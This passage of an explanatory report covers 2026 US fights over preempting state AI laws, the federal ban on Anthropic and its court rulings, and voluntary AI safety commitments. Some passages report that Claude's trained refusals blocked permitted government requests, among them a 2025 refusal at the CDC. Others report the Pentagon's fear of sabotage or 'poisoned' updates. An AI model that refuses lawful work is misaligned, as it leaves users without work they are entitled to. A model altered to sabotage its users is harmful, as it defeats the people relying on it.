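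At the end of September, senators from both parties asked NTIA to release the guidance, according to Roll Call's *Senators press administration for answers on broadband funds* (2026). Commerce had still not issued the AI condition, but the remaining money was on hold for every state, including those with no AI law that federal officials object to. NTIA has not blamed the AI condition for the delay, but a legislator considering an AI bill might well decide that the bill is not worth the risk of years of waiting or litigation. This pressure is probably strongest in poorer, rural states, since California and New York can more easily do without the money.

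The administration has been more direct with California's internet rules. It gave Governor Gavin Newsom until November 1, 2026, to accept a $1.42 billion broadband grant on the condition that the state not enforce those rules for 14 years, according to Dayen (2026), in *Trump Administration Could Nullify California Internet Protections*. Under Trump's AI order, agencies are to consider a similar condition for discretionary grants. A state would sign a binding agreement not to enforce its AI laws while it receives the money, though the laws would remain valid. The federal government gives states and cities more than $250 billion a year in discretionary grants, and how freely an agency can add such a condition depends on the statute that authorizes each grant.

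### The communications and trade regulators

Trump also instructed the chairmen of the FCC and the FTC, which Congress set up as independent commissions. He wanted the FCC to consider a national reporting standard for AI models that would replace conflicting state rules. Eleven months earlier, he had revoked the federal reporting duty that Biden created.

Biden at least had an arguable statutory basis in the Defense Production Act, but the FCC regulates telecommunications under the Communications Act, and running an AI model is not a telecommunications service. FCC chairman Brendan Carr had said he was "taking a look" at whether the act gave him authority over AI. Even supporters of preemption doubt that it does. One of them, Lawrence Spiwak, called the attempt "a Quixotic exercise in futility" in a passage Bullock quotes. The Supreme Court's demand for clear authorization from Congress would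 make the attempt even harder.

The FTC has a better starting point, because its statute forbids deceptive business practices in almost every industry. It published a proposed policy statement on July 1, 2026, nearly four months after Trump's deadline. *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* (Moriarty, 2026) notes that the proposal came out hours before a holiday weekend. The FTC (2026) reasons that consumers expect AI systems to be accurate and objective, so a company that distorts its system's answers for undisclosed ideological ends may be deceiving them. It says a state law that forces companies to distort answers in this way would be "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". The commission cited Colorado's law as an example and took comments until July 31.

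Bullock had already explained why this theory would probably fail in court. Colorado's original law prohibited only "unlawful" discrimination, so it could require a false answer only if some other law already did. A company does not deceive its customers if it tells them how it adjusts a model's answers. As far as he could tell, the FTC had never used its deception power to preempt a state civil rights or consumer protection law. A policy statement also lacks the force of a rule, so a judge would be free to disagree with it.

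State attorneys general objected more broadly in their comment on the proposal (State Attorneys General, 2026). They agreed with the FTC that consumers value accurate AI, but argued that models are not inherently unbiased and that removing unlawful bias is part of making them work properly. They also accused the commission of wrongly suggesting that state and federal law cannot both regulate AI.

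The FTC's policy may matter more to companies than to states, because the commission cannot repeal Colorado's law but can bring a case against a developer. A company that changes a hiring tool to satisfy a state regulator might then have to explain the change to the FTC.

### Asking Congress

Of the bodies named in the order, only Congress could create the single national rule Trump wanted, and it had already declined to. In May 2025 the House included a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws in Trump's tax and spending bill. The Senate turned the ban into a funding condition, and under the final drafts a state would have risked its broadband money only if it accepted part of a new $500 million. On July 1, 2025, senators voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. Opposition was weaker than the vote suggests, because a compromise had just collapsed and even supporters of the ban voted to drop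 it. By November, Republican leaders were looking for another way to pass preemption (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). They failed to get it into the annual defense bill, and Trump announced his order days later.

The order directed two White House advisers to draft a bill that would preempt conflicting state laws, except those on child safety, most data center matters and the states' own use of AI. The White House published its legislative framework in March 2026.

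In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, made a more serious offer. Their draft bill would stop states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years. In return, large developers would have to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's objection that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Still, unlike the ban proposed in 2025, the draft would replace state duties with federal ones.

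By mid-September members of both chambers had introduced dozens of AI bills, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). One, which Matsui cosponsored, would repeal Trump's order. In *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, McDaniel (2026) found lawmakers more willing to regulate AI than before but did not expect them to move quickly. Democrats won control of Congress in November, and they will probably want stricter federal requirements in exchange for preempting state ones.

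### Is one national standard better?

Trump argued in the order that 50 sets of rules are hard to comply with, especially for start-ups, and that the burden could cause the United States to lose its lead over rival countries. There is also a democratic argument, because a developer usually sells the same model nationwide and the strictest large state can end up setting the rule for everyone. Texans may then use a product shaped by California legislators they cannot vote for. Congress exists to settle national questions, so it is reasonable to want it to settle this one.

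Many state officials also want Congress to act. In September 2026 a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general urged it to create a comprehensive framework for AI development immediately (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI*, 2026). The states' main objection is that Trump wants to remove their laws before a federal law replaces them, which they say would leave their residents with little protection. They can also point out that national companies in insurance, banking and many other industries have long operated under different state rules.

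The concern about start-ups is fair for a law like Colorado's, which covered many ordinary businesses that use AI. It is much weaker for the laws on frontier models, because the main duties in those laws fall on very large companies.

### What California, New York and Illinois require

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold in Biden's order. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue have the heaviest duties and must publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, and may not punish employees who raise safety concerns. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

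New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act about a week after Trump signed his order. From January 1, 2027, frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. A first violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million (The Paypers, 2026, *New York RAISE Act*). The state had opened registration for these companies by November 2026.

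Illinois enacted a similar law, SB 315, in July 2026, seven months after the order. It also takes effect at the start of 2027. From 2028 it will require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year, a requirement no other state had imposed, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

A company can meet much of what all three laws require by adopting one safety framework and reporting incidents early, so the patchwork is less of a problem here than Trump suggested. The Illinois audit is the main additional requirement. A president cannot revoke these laws the way Trump revoked Biden's order.

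The state laws may be most vulnerable on free speech grounds. Trump told the Commerce Department to identify state laws that unconstitutionally compel developers to disclose information, and in 2024 the Ninth Circuit blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they define and moderate hate speech and disinformation. California would answer that a developer's safety procedures and incident reports are more factual and less political than content moderation policies. The free speech argument is considerably more promising for the administration than the interstate commerce argument, but the Justice Department could have made it without Trump's order.

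## The February 2026 ban on Anthropic's products

On February 27, 2026, Trump told every federal agency in a Truth Social post to stop using the products of Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, and agencies began to comply the same day. About an hour after the post, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced further measures on X, and he signed formal documents the following week. Two federal courts have since ruled on the measures against Anthropic, with one striking down most of those it reviewed and the other upholding the only one before it.

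### The dispute over Claude's terms of use

American defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. They prohibited the mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare", in which an AI system could pick a target and attack it without a human decision. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits and could not directly see how the military used its model.

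In fall 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and make Claude available "for all lawful uses". In January 2026, Hegseth required a similar clause in all the department's AI contracts. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but insisted on keeping two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended them by arguing that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

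The Pentagon held that military decisions belong to the government, so a supplier should not be able to prohibit lawful uses of its product. A spokesman denied any interest in mass surveillance or in autonomous weapons without human involvement, WFMD reported. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, had more specific worries. He said the company's leaders had told him in December that the military would have to call them in real time if it needed an exception. He also said an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation during a conversation with another contractor. Amodei told the Pentagon before the ban that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

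The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank that supports Trump's policies, later put the government's case in more general terms. Its senior fellow Joel Thayer said that a company may criticize the government and refuse to do business with it, but cannot expect to become embedded in military systems while "reserving a private veto over lawful operations" (AFPI).

Hegseth threatened to do considerably more than switch suppliers, the normal response to such a disagreement. At a meeting on February 24, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but he gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label Congress created for suppliers who might sabotage government systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the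 restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Claude endangers the military and the second that the military needs it. On February 26, Amodei wrote publicly that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree.

### Two posts and two designations

Trump posted at 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline. In the post, which cited no law, he wrote that he was "directing EVERY Federal Agency" to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE all use of Anthropic's technology". Agencies that already used it, like the Pentagon, would have six months to phase it out. He said the government would not do business with the company again, and threatened to use "the Full Power of the Presidency" against it, with "major civil and criminal consequences to follow", if it did not help with the transition.

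In his own post, Hegseth directed his department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He declared that, effective immediately, no company doing business with the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, this barred a company selling boots to the Army from using Claude to write its advertisements. He said the decision was final.

The paperwork came afterwards, beginning on Monday, March 2, when Michael wrote a four-page memo arguing that Anthropic was a risk. On March 3, Hegseth signed formal determinations under two statutes. Anthropic received the notices on March 4. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft of a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." On March 5, the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products and told them to write the prohibition into defense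 contracts.

The two statutes have similar names for the same kind of risk, but they differ in their wording and in who reviews a decision.

| Measure | What it required | Legal authority cited | Reviewing court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump's post, February 27 | Every federal agency stops using Anthropic's products | None | Federal district court in San Francisco |
| Hegseth's post, February 27 | Military contractors end all business with Anthropic; the Pentagon designates it a supply chain risk | None | Federal district court in San Francisco |
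| First designation, March 3 | The Pentagon excludes Anthropic from contracts and subcontracts for national security systems | 10 U.S.C. 3252, enacted after a 2010 Senate report on cyberattacks | Federal district court in San Francisco |
| Second designation, March 3 | The Pentagon excludes Claude from its supply chain, including its contractors' work for it | 41 U.S.C. 4713, from a 2018 law on supply chain security | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |

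Anthropic filed two lawsuits on March 9 because no single court could hear all its claims. Congress requires suppliers to challenge a section 4713 exclusion within 60 days in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, and bars every other court from reviewing it. Section 3252 has no such rule, so Anthropic could challenge that designation and both posts in a district court.

### How agencies, contractors and customers reacted

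In 2026, agencies treated Trump's post itself as direction to act, whereas the military had waited for formal direction after his 2017 posts about transgender troops. That Friday, the General Services Administration (GSA) suspended all Anthropic models on the shared AI platform it runs for the government, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked access to Claude. The head of the Federal Housing Finance Agency announced on X that his agency was ending all use of Anthropic's products. State Department officials told staff to "cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP", citing "POTUS" (the president).

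On Saturday, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission turned down a request to authorize a Claude model. On Monday, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reposted Trump's message and wrote that his department was ending its use of Claude at the president's direction. The Energy Department's nuclear weapons agency sent Anthropic stop-work orders, and Department of Homeland Security leaders ordered firewall blocks. Several of these agencies cut off access immediately, although Trump had allowed six months for those already using the products.

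Contractors had a harder problem, because Hegseth had barred them from all dealings with Anthropic without saying how he would enforce the ban. Law firms sent alerts suggesting that clients reconsider their relationships with the company. Defense contractors began to assess how much they relied on Claude, and many looked for ways to stop using it. One partner, whose contract with Anthropic was worth millions of dollars a year, switched to a competing model for its Food and Drug Administration work. Trade associations told the court that companies had terminated contracts and frozen partnerships, and that their members had "no clear guidance" about products Claude had already contributed to.

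More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic to ask how the measures would affect them, and investors raised concerns too. The company estimated that it would lose between half and all of its revenue from defense contractors and other clients connected to the Pentagon, and several billion dollars of its total revenue in 2026. These were a plaintiff's forecasts, but the government did not rebut them. It pointed out that Anthropic's revenue had grown in the spring, but by then a court had blocked most of the measures, so the growth is poor evidence of the effect they would have had.

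### The first rulings, in March and April

Judge Rita Lin, who heard the San Francisco case, blocked both posts and the section 3252 designation on March 26. In her order, she called it an "Orwellian notion" that the government could brand an American company a potential adversary in such circumstances, as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Appeals court rejects Anthropic's bid to block Pentagon blacklisting* (2026). She did not require the Pentagon to use Claude or prevent it from switching to other suppliers by lawful means. The government appealed on April 2 but did not request an emergency stay.

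Lin had no power over the section 4713 exclusion. On April 8, three judges of the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend it while they considered the case. They weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing how the military obtains AI during a war, according to the Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. An industry group complained of "substantial business uncertainty," the Associated Press reported in *Appeals court decides against Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle*. But the two rulings were compatible. Anthropic was shut out of Pentagon contracts and could keep working with other agencies, according to MeriTalk.

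The separation was less clear in practice. On April 7, Anthropic announced a program to use its new Mythos model for cyber defense, and ten days later Amodei discussed it with senior White House officials. According to news reports that Anthropic gave the court, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, had begun deploying Mythos around this time.

### Trump's instruction to the agencies

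On August 27, Lin issued a final judgment without a trial because the two sides agreed on the essential facts. Anthropic had sued the agencies that carried out Trump's instruction rather than Trump himself, just as the steel companies had sued Truman's Secretary of Commerce.

Anthropic's first claim was that the agencies had punished it for its speech. It had to show that its public statements were a substantial reason for the measures, and the government could then answer that it would have taken them anyway. Lin found much of her evidence in the posts. Trump had called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY", and Hegseth had complained of its "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric". Michael wrote in his memo that the risk had increased because Anthropic was behaving "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin also thought that announcing the punishment online before anyone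 had started the formal process made little sense except to make an example of the company.

The government replied that it acted because Anthropic refused to sign, and that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused quietly. Lin noted that Anthropic's restrictions had been in place for two years without anyone calling them a security risk. That isn't conclusive, since the Pentagon had only recently decided to insist on the new clause. The ban's scope was better evidence for her view, because a dispute over autonomous weapons might explain why the Pentagon would drop Claude but not why the housing finance agency had to.

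Lin also held that the measures were too broad to qualify for a legal test more favorable to the government. Under that test, courts weigh the government's needs as an employer or customer against the right of its employees and contractors to speak. She reasoned that a customer who stops buying from a supplier does not usually forbid others to trade with it. She added that the government would lose under that test too, since it had shown no security reason for measures this broad. At the hearing, the government's lawyer had declined to say whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment.

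In *Trump v. Hawaii*, the president's hostile remarks did not defeat a formal proclamation that mentioned none of them. Lin also had to address a similar ruling from earlier in 2026, in which the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court above her, found no retaliation in an executive order on federal employees' unions. The Ninth Circuit reasoned that the order contained no retaliatory language and that the hostile remarks appeared only in talking points issued with it. Lin distinguished that case because Trump and Hegseth had put their hostility into the instructions themselves. Lawyers drafting an executive order would probably have removed the hostile language, but Trump and Hegseth skipped that step, and the language became some of Anthropic's best evidence.

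Lin also ruled for Anthropic on due process, the constitutional right to fair procedure. The government had damaged the company's reputation and taken away its right to compete for federal work. The government must give notice and a chance to respond before taking such steps, unless the matter is urgent, and Anthropic had received neither. Lin relied partly on a ruling that the D.C. Circuit had issued nine days earlier for Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors that the Pentagon had labeled a "Chinese military company".

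A chance for Anthropic to respond might have mattered a good deal. Michael's main fear was that the company could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. According to evidence the government did not contest, Anthropic cannot access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and the Pentagon tests each new version before use. Michael repeated the fear in a sworn statement on March 17, but another, submitted a week later, discussed only the risk from future updates.

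These rulings protected Anthropic from every agency that had acted on the post, but they did not establish that Trump lacked the power to give the instruction. Anthropic had also argued that the post was ultra vires under the *Youngstown* test because it rested on neither a statute nor the Constitution. But it cited four procurement statutes only as examples and did not claim that Trump had violated any of them. Lin followed *Dalton*, under which a president who exceeds a statute does not automatically violate the Constitution. She found that Anthropic had not shown that Trump clearly lacked constitutional authority of his own, but she did not hold that he had it.

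This was the only claim Anthropic lost against every defendant, and it concerns the most important question about presidential posts in general. Lin called the post a "Presidential Directive" throughout and never treated it as less of a directive because of where Trump had published it. If Trump had used the same kind of post to tell agencies to stop using Claude because another model was cheaper, Anthropic would have had a much weaker case.

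### Why nine agencies lost under section 558(b) and five did not

The APA, at 5 U.S.C. 558(b), forbids an agency to impose a sanction or issue an order "except within jurisdiction delegated to the agency and as authorized by law". Anthropic argued that agencies broke this rule when they ended its access to federal work. Lin agreed that the agencies' orders carrying out the president's instruction were not "authorized by law", because the instruction was retaliatory and gave the company no fair procedure.

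The agencies described their actions as "internal IT housekeeping", a choice among optional AI products. That argument is reasonable in the abstract, since an agency that replaces one chatbot with another is not usually punishing anyone, but it failed because agency after agency had said it was acting on the president's instruction.

Anthropic still had to show that each agency had taken final action under the two-part test from *Bennett*. Lin found that nine agencies had finished making their decisions and that Anthropic had lost them as customers as a result. The nine were the Defense, Treasury, State, Energy and Homeland Security departments, the Federal Housing Finance Agency, GSA, the Office of Personnel Management and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

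The other five were the Commerce Department, the Department of Health and Human Services, the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), NASA and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). They had also started to comply, but Lin did not find enough evidence that their decisions were final. The VA, for example, had suspended access only "until further guidance is received", and the health department had told employees to look for possible alternatives. But an SEC official had ordered the removal of Claude so that nobody could use it, which sounds about as final as some of the actions that Lin held unlawful.

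The distinction made little practical difference to Anthropic, because these five agencies still lost on the free speech and due process claims. But it suggests that a cautious agency might respond to the next such post by pausing and asking for guidance, so that it follows the president without necessarily taking an action that someone can challenge under the APA. Four other defendants, including the Social Security Administration and the Federal Reserve Board, won on every claim because Anthropic conceded that it had no evidence they had taken part.

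### Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings

Hegseth had told contractors that they could not do business with Anthropic. The government conceded that no statute let him forbid this, but it argued that the court had nothing to review, because he could not have meant to issue an order that he had no authority to issue.

Lin rejected this argument. Hegseth led the department, had called his decision final, and had made it effective immediately, so any company that dealt with both Anthropic and the Pentagon was already violating his order. He could also easily enforce it, because the Pentagon has wide freedom to choose its contractors and could quietly stop hiring those that disobeyed. At the March hearing, government lawyers had refused to agree to an injunction against the ban. Lin cited *CropLife*, the case about the pesticide press release, as precedent for treating an informal announcement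 as binding.

She seems clearly right on this point. If courts could not review an order because the official lacked the authority to issue it, the most plainly unlawful orders would be the hardest to challenge. Contractors also had good reason to take the post seriously, because a company that lost Pentagon business for ignoring it might never find out why.

The other half of Hegseth's post directed his department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. The government argued that this only started a process that the March 3 designation completed. Lin found it "a close call" whether this half was also final, but she did not have to decide, because she concluded that the designation was unlawful whether or not she considered the post separately.

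### The section 3252 designation

Section 3252 covers the danger that "an adversary" will sabotage a national security system, "maliciously introduce unwanted function" into it, or otherwise undermine it. When the Pentagon first wrote instructions for using this power, in 2012, it described the threat as coming from foreign intelligence services, terrorists and "other hostile elements".

Michael argued in his memo that Anthropic met the definition because its contract terms gave it an "operational veto". Lin answered that Congress was concerned with hidden attacks, and that a company which openly refuses a contract term is not hiding anything. If stubbornness in a negotiation were enough, the Pentagon could apply the label to nearly any difficult supplier.

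In court, the government shifted to arguing that Anthropic might someday deliver a deliberately "poisoned" update. NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reports that the government's lawyers called AI models "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon cannot check them the way it checks hardware. This is a serious argument, because testing a model on likely situations does not prove how it will behave in unlikely ones. But it applies to every advanced model, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than its competitors. The government was left claiming that Anthropic in particular could not be trusted, and its evidence was mostly that the company had criticized the Pentagon.

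The Pentagon had also skipped steps that Congress and its own regulations required. Before making a designation, the secretary must determine in writing that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and must tell congressional committees which ones he considered. Hegseth signed a statement that none were available, but neither he nor anyone else discussed any specific alternative, such as ending the contract normally. The regulations also call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. Michael wrote it instead, while he was negotiating with Anthropic.

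Lin found that the official reasons were weak and probably a pretext. The Pentagon had recorded no supply chain concern about Anthropic before February 27, and Michael completed his justification one business day after Hegseth announced the result. In a 2022 immigration case, the Supreme Court let an official reach a conclusion he was known to prefer, but that official had first spent six weeks reconsidering the matter. Michael's email about being "very close" to a deal, sent the day after the designation, made it even harder to believe that he regarded Anthropic as a likely saboteur.

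Lin therefore set aside the designation and Hegseth's post, and granted a permanent injunction against carrying out Trump's post. She refused to delay it by even a week because the government had been under her temporary order for five months without pointing to any harm. The Pentagon remained free to buy its AI from another company.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling on the section 4713 exclusion

Four weeks later, on September 25, the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation 2–1 in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for concluding that Claude posed the kind of risk the statute covers.

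Katsas began with Anthropic's admission that it trains Claude to refuse certain tasks. These restrictions had stopped Claude more than once from doing what government users asked. The two sides had also recently disagreed about whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation. In his view, this left the Pentagon unsure whether the model would "perform as needed and intended". He and Rao had pressed the same point at oral argument in May, when Katsas called the model "still unpredictable" and Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

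The majority found no violation of due process. Section 4713 normally requires notice and a chance to respond before an exclusion, but an agency head may postpone both if an urgent national security interest requires immediate action. The majority considered it enough that the Pentagon had promptly told Anthropic about the exclusion and the reasons for it, and had then let the company contest it.

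The majority also rejected the free speech claim. It accepted that the Constitution protects Anthropic's advocacy and that the exclusion hurt the company, but it found no link between the advocacy and the exclusion. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces the reasoning, which rests largely on the timeline. Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI since its founding, and the Pentagon had still given it a contract. In January 2026, Amodei published a long essay calling for safeguards on AI weapons, and the Pentagon kept negotiating, acting only after he refused the clause. Katsas gave little weight to the insults in Hegseth's post, writing that such rhetoric "seldom provides a sound basis" for judging whether the executive acted lawfully. He read the post as mainly a complaint about the refusal to sign.

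Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She concluded that the statute did not authorize the exclusion, so she did not have to reach the free speech claim. At oral argument she had called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach by the government" and said she saw no evidence that the company had acted maliciously. Those remarks suggest a view close to Lin's, that a supply chain statute is aimed at people who mean to do harm.

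### Why the two courts could differ

Part of the explanation is that section 3252 concerns what "an adversary" may do, while section 4713 concerns what "any person" may do. Congress also used broader verbs in section 4713, the newer law, which covers anyone who might "otherwise manipulate" a product's design or operation to disrupt or manipulate its use. A court can find that Anthropic is not an adversary but is a person whose choices about Claude's design could interfere with the Pentagon's work. On this reading, the supplier's motive matters much less under section 4713.

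The wording doesn't settle the matter, though, because "manipulate" appears in a list with "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and courts often read a general word in light of the more specific ones around it. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress had described the threats it had in mind. It is also odd to say that a company manipulates a product by selling it with restrictions the customer knows about. The CCIA, a trade association of technology companies, objects in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling broadens what counts as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of their position.

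The courts were also judging different acts. Lin reviewed a government-wide ban and a boycott that reached into contractors' private business. The D.C. Circuit reviewed only the Pentagon's decision about its own systems and the contractors that work on them. Courts have long been reluctant to tell the military what to buy, and an exclusion limited to the Pentagon looks much more like a purchasing decision than Trump's or Hegseth's post does.

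But these differences do not fully explain why the courts disagreed about the government's motive for acting against Anthropic, which both judged from nearly the same events. Lin took the insults in the posts as direct evidence of motive, while Katsas gave them almost no weight. Katsas attributed the Pentagon's action to the refusal to sign, which had come just before it. Lin asked why the Pentagon did more than end the contract, and concluded that the public criticism was the reason. Each may be right about a different measure. The refusal is a good explanation for why the Pentagon wanted Claude out of its systems, but a poor one for the boycott, which did nothing to make those systems more reliable.

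Lin and Katsas also disagreed about the evidence of risk. Lin gave little weight to Claude's 2025 refusal at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, because the agency was using the ordinary commercial model and Anthropic had worked to fix the problem once it knew. Katsas treated past refusals as a sign that Claude might fail the military when it mattered. A buyer may reasonably have that concern, but it is more about reliability than sabotage, and it is less obvious that Congress meant this statute to address it. Notice & Comment, a law blog, describes the statute as rarely used.

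Neither ruling binds the other court. Lin answers to the Ninth Circuit, and the D.C. Circuit had no power over her case.

### The appeals and the position of contractors

On October 13, Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear its case (rehearing en banc). It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Anthropic also said that Hegseth had skipped the notice Congress required and that the ruling conflicts with Lin's.

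The court had not ruled on the request by November 20. Full courts rarely agree to rehear a case, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks this court probably will. He points to three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed rulings that had sided with the executive. Both sides had agreed to put the government's appeal of Lin's March order on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled, and it was still on hold when she issued her final judgment. A final judgment normally replaces a temporary order, so the appeal now matters less.

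For now, the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its systems and out of the work contractors do for it. Under Lin's judgment, it may not stop those contractors from using Claude for anything else. Some may stop anyway, even though Hegseth had no authority to demand it, because that might be simpler than proving they never used Claude in their military work. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers at Blank Rome advise contractors to consider whether to give up Anthropic's products entirely.

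## Voluntary safety promises in 2023 and 2026

Anthropic's chief executive signed a safety accord with Trump at the White House seven months after Trump banned the company's products. Anthropic had made similar promises to Biden in 2023. Both presidents lacked clear power to require most of what they wanted, so they relied on voluntary commitments, which are public promises to the government that no law obliges a company to make.

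### What companies promised Biden

On July 21, 2023, the White House announced commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies joined that September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple signed in July 2024.

The companies promised to have employees and outsiders test their models for dangers such as help with biological weapons or hacking, and to share what they learned about risks with governments and each other. They also agreed to protect unreleased model weights from theft and reward outsiders who reported flaws. Finally, they promised to mark AI-generated audio and images, report publicly on what their models could and could not do, study risks to society, and work on problems such as climate change and cancer.

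The promises covered fewer models than most people probably assumed. The July version applied only to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", which included GPT-4 and Claude 2. Under a literal reading, the promises would not cover a company's most powerful model yet if a competitor's model was slightly more powerful. For the companies that signed in September, the White House changed the comparison to each company's own most advanced model.

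The companies said they intended to keep the promises until regulations covered the same issues. The promises were never part of Biden's AI order, so Trump did not undo them when he revoked the order and its compulsory reporting in 2025.

### When a broken promise is deception

A company that broke one of these promises might be deceiving its customers, even though it would not violate any law on AI safety. The FTC can act against a statement that is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decisions. It does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive.

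The commission has long used this power against companies that break their own privacy policies, even when no law required them to have a policy. In 2011 it accused Facebook of telling users they could keep information private and then sharing it. Facebook settled and accepted an order governing its conduct. The commission later accused it of violating that order, and in 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion.

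If a developer advertised that outside experts test every new model, and then released one that no outsider had tested, the FTC would have a fairly good case, because the claim is specific and a hospital choosing a model would care whether it was true. Its case would be much weaker against a company that had promised only to work on "advancing privacy", because almost anything could count as keeping that promise. A developer might also argue that it made the promise to the White House, not to customers, but that defense would probably fail if it had repeated the promise on its own website.

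Even with a strong case, the FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deception of this kind. It must first obtain an order and can then seek fines if the company violates that order, as the FTC did with Facebook. Customers cannot sue under the FTC's statute, but state attorneys general can enforce similar state consumer laws. Nobody appears to have brought such a case over the 2023 commitments.

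### Scoring the companies

The FTC would need to know that a company had broken its promise before bringing a case, which is hard to tell from outside. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, looked for evidence in what the companies had published. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, each based on the exact wording, and applied them to all 16 signers.

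A company earned a point only if its own documents showed by the end of 2024 that it had done what it promised. Leaks and press reports did not count. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 combinations and agreed on 76 percent, and the whole team settled the rest.

The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic (80), Google (77) and Microsoft (73). Apple came last with 13 percent, but it had signed only five months before the cutoff. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 percent, compared with 45 percent for those that signed in September.

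Companies scored well on promises they had commercial reasons to keep. All 16 reported what their models could do, which also helps promote their products. Fourteen got full scores for marking AI-generated audio and images, though many of them got them by default because they made no models that produce either.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17 percent. Eleven of the 16, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero. The paper also gives this average as 22.9 percent, but it cannot exceed 21 percent because none of the other five companies scored above two thirds. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing information with the government, through their agreements with the AI Safety Institute.

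A score of zero means that a company published no adequate proof that it did the work, though it may still have done it. The companies had promised to publish information only under the commitment on public reporting, and they had good reason not to disclose how they protect their model weights, since the details could help thieves. Some signers barely develop models, so the commitment on weights hardly applied to them.

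The scoring could also be generous, since Wang and colleagues credited useful steps even when a company's other conduct conflicted with them. Meta earned the point for protecting children by working with child safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some abuse. The scores also cannot show that the promises changed companies' behavior. The researchers suspect that the first signers' business practices already fit the commitments better.

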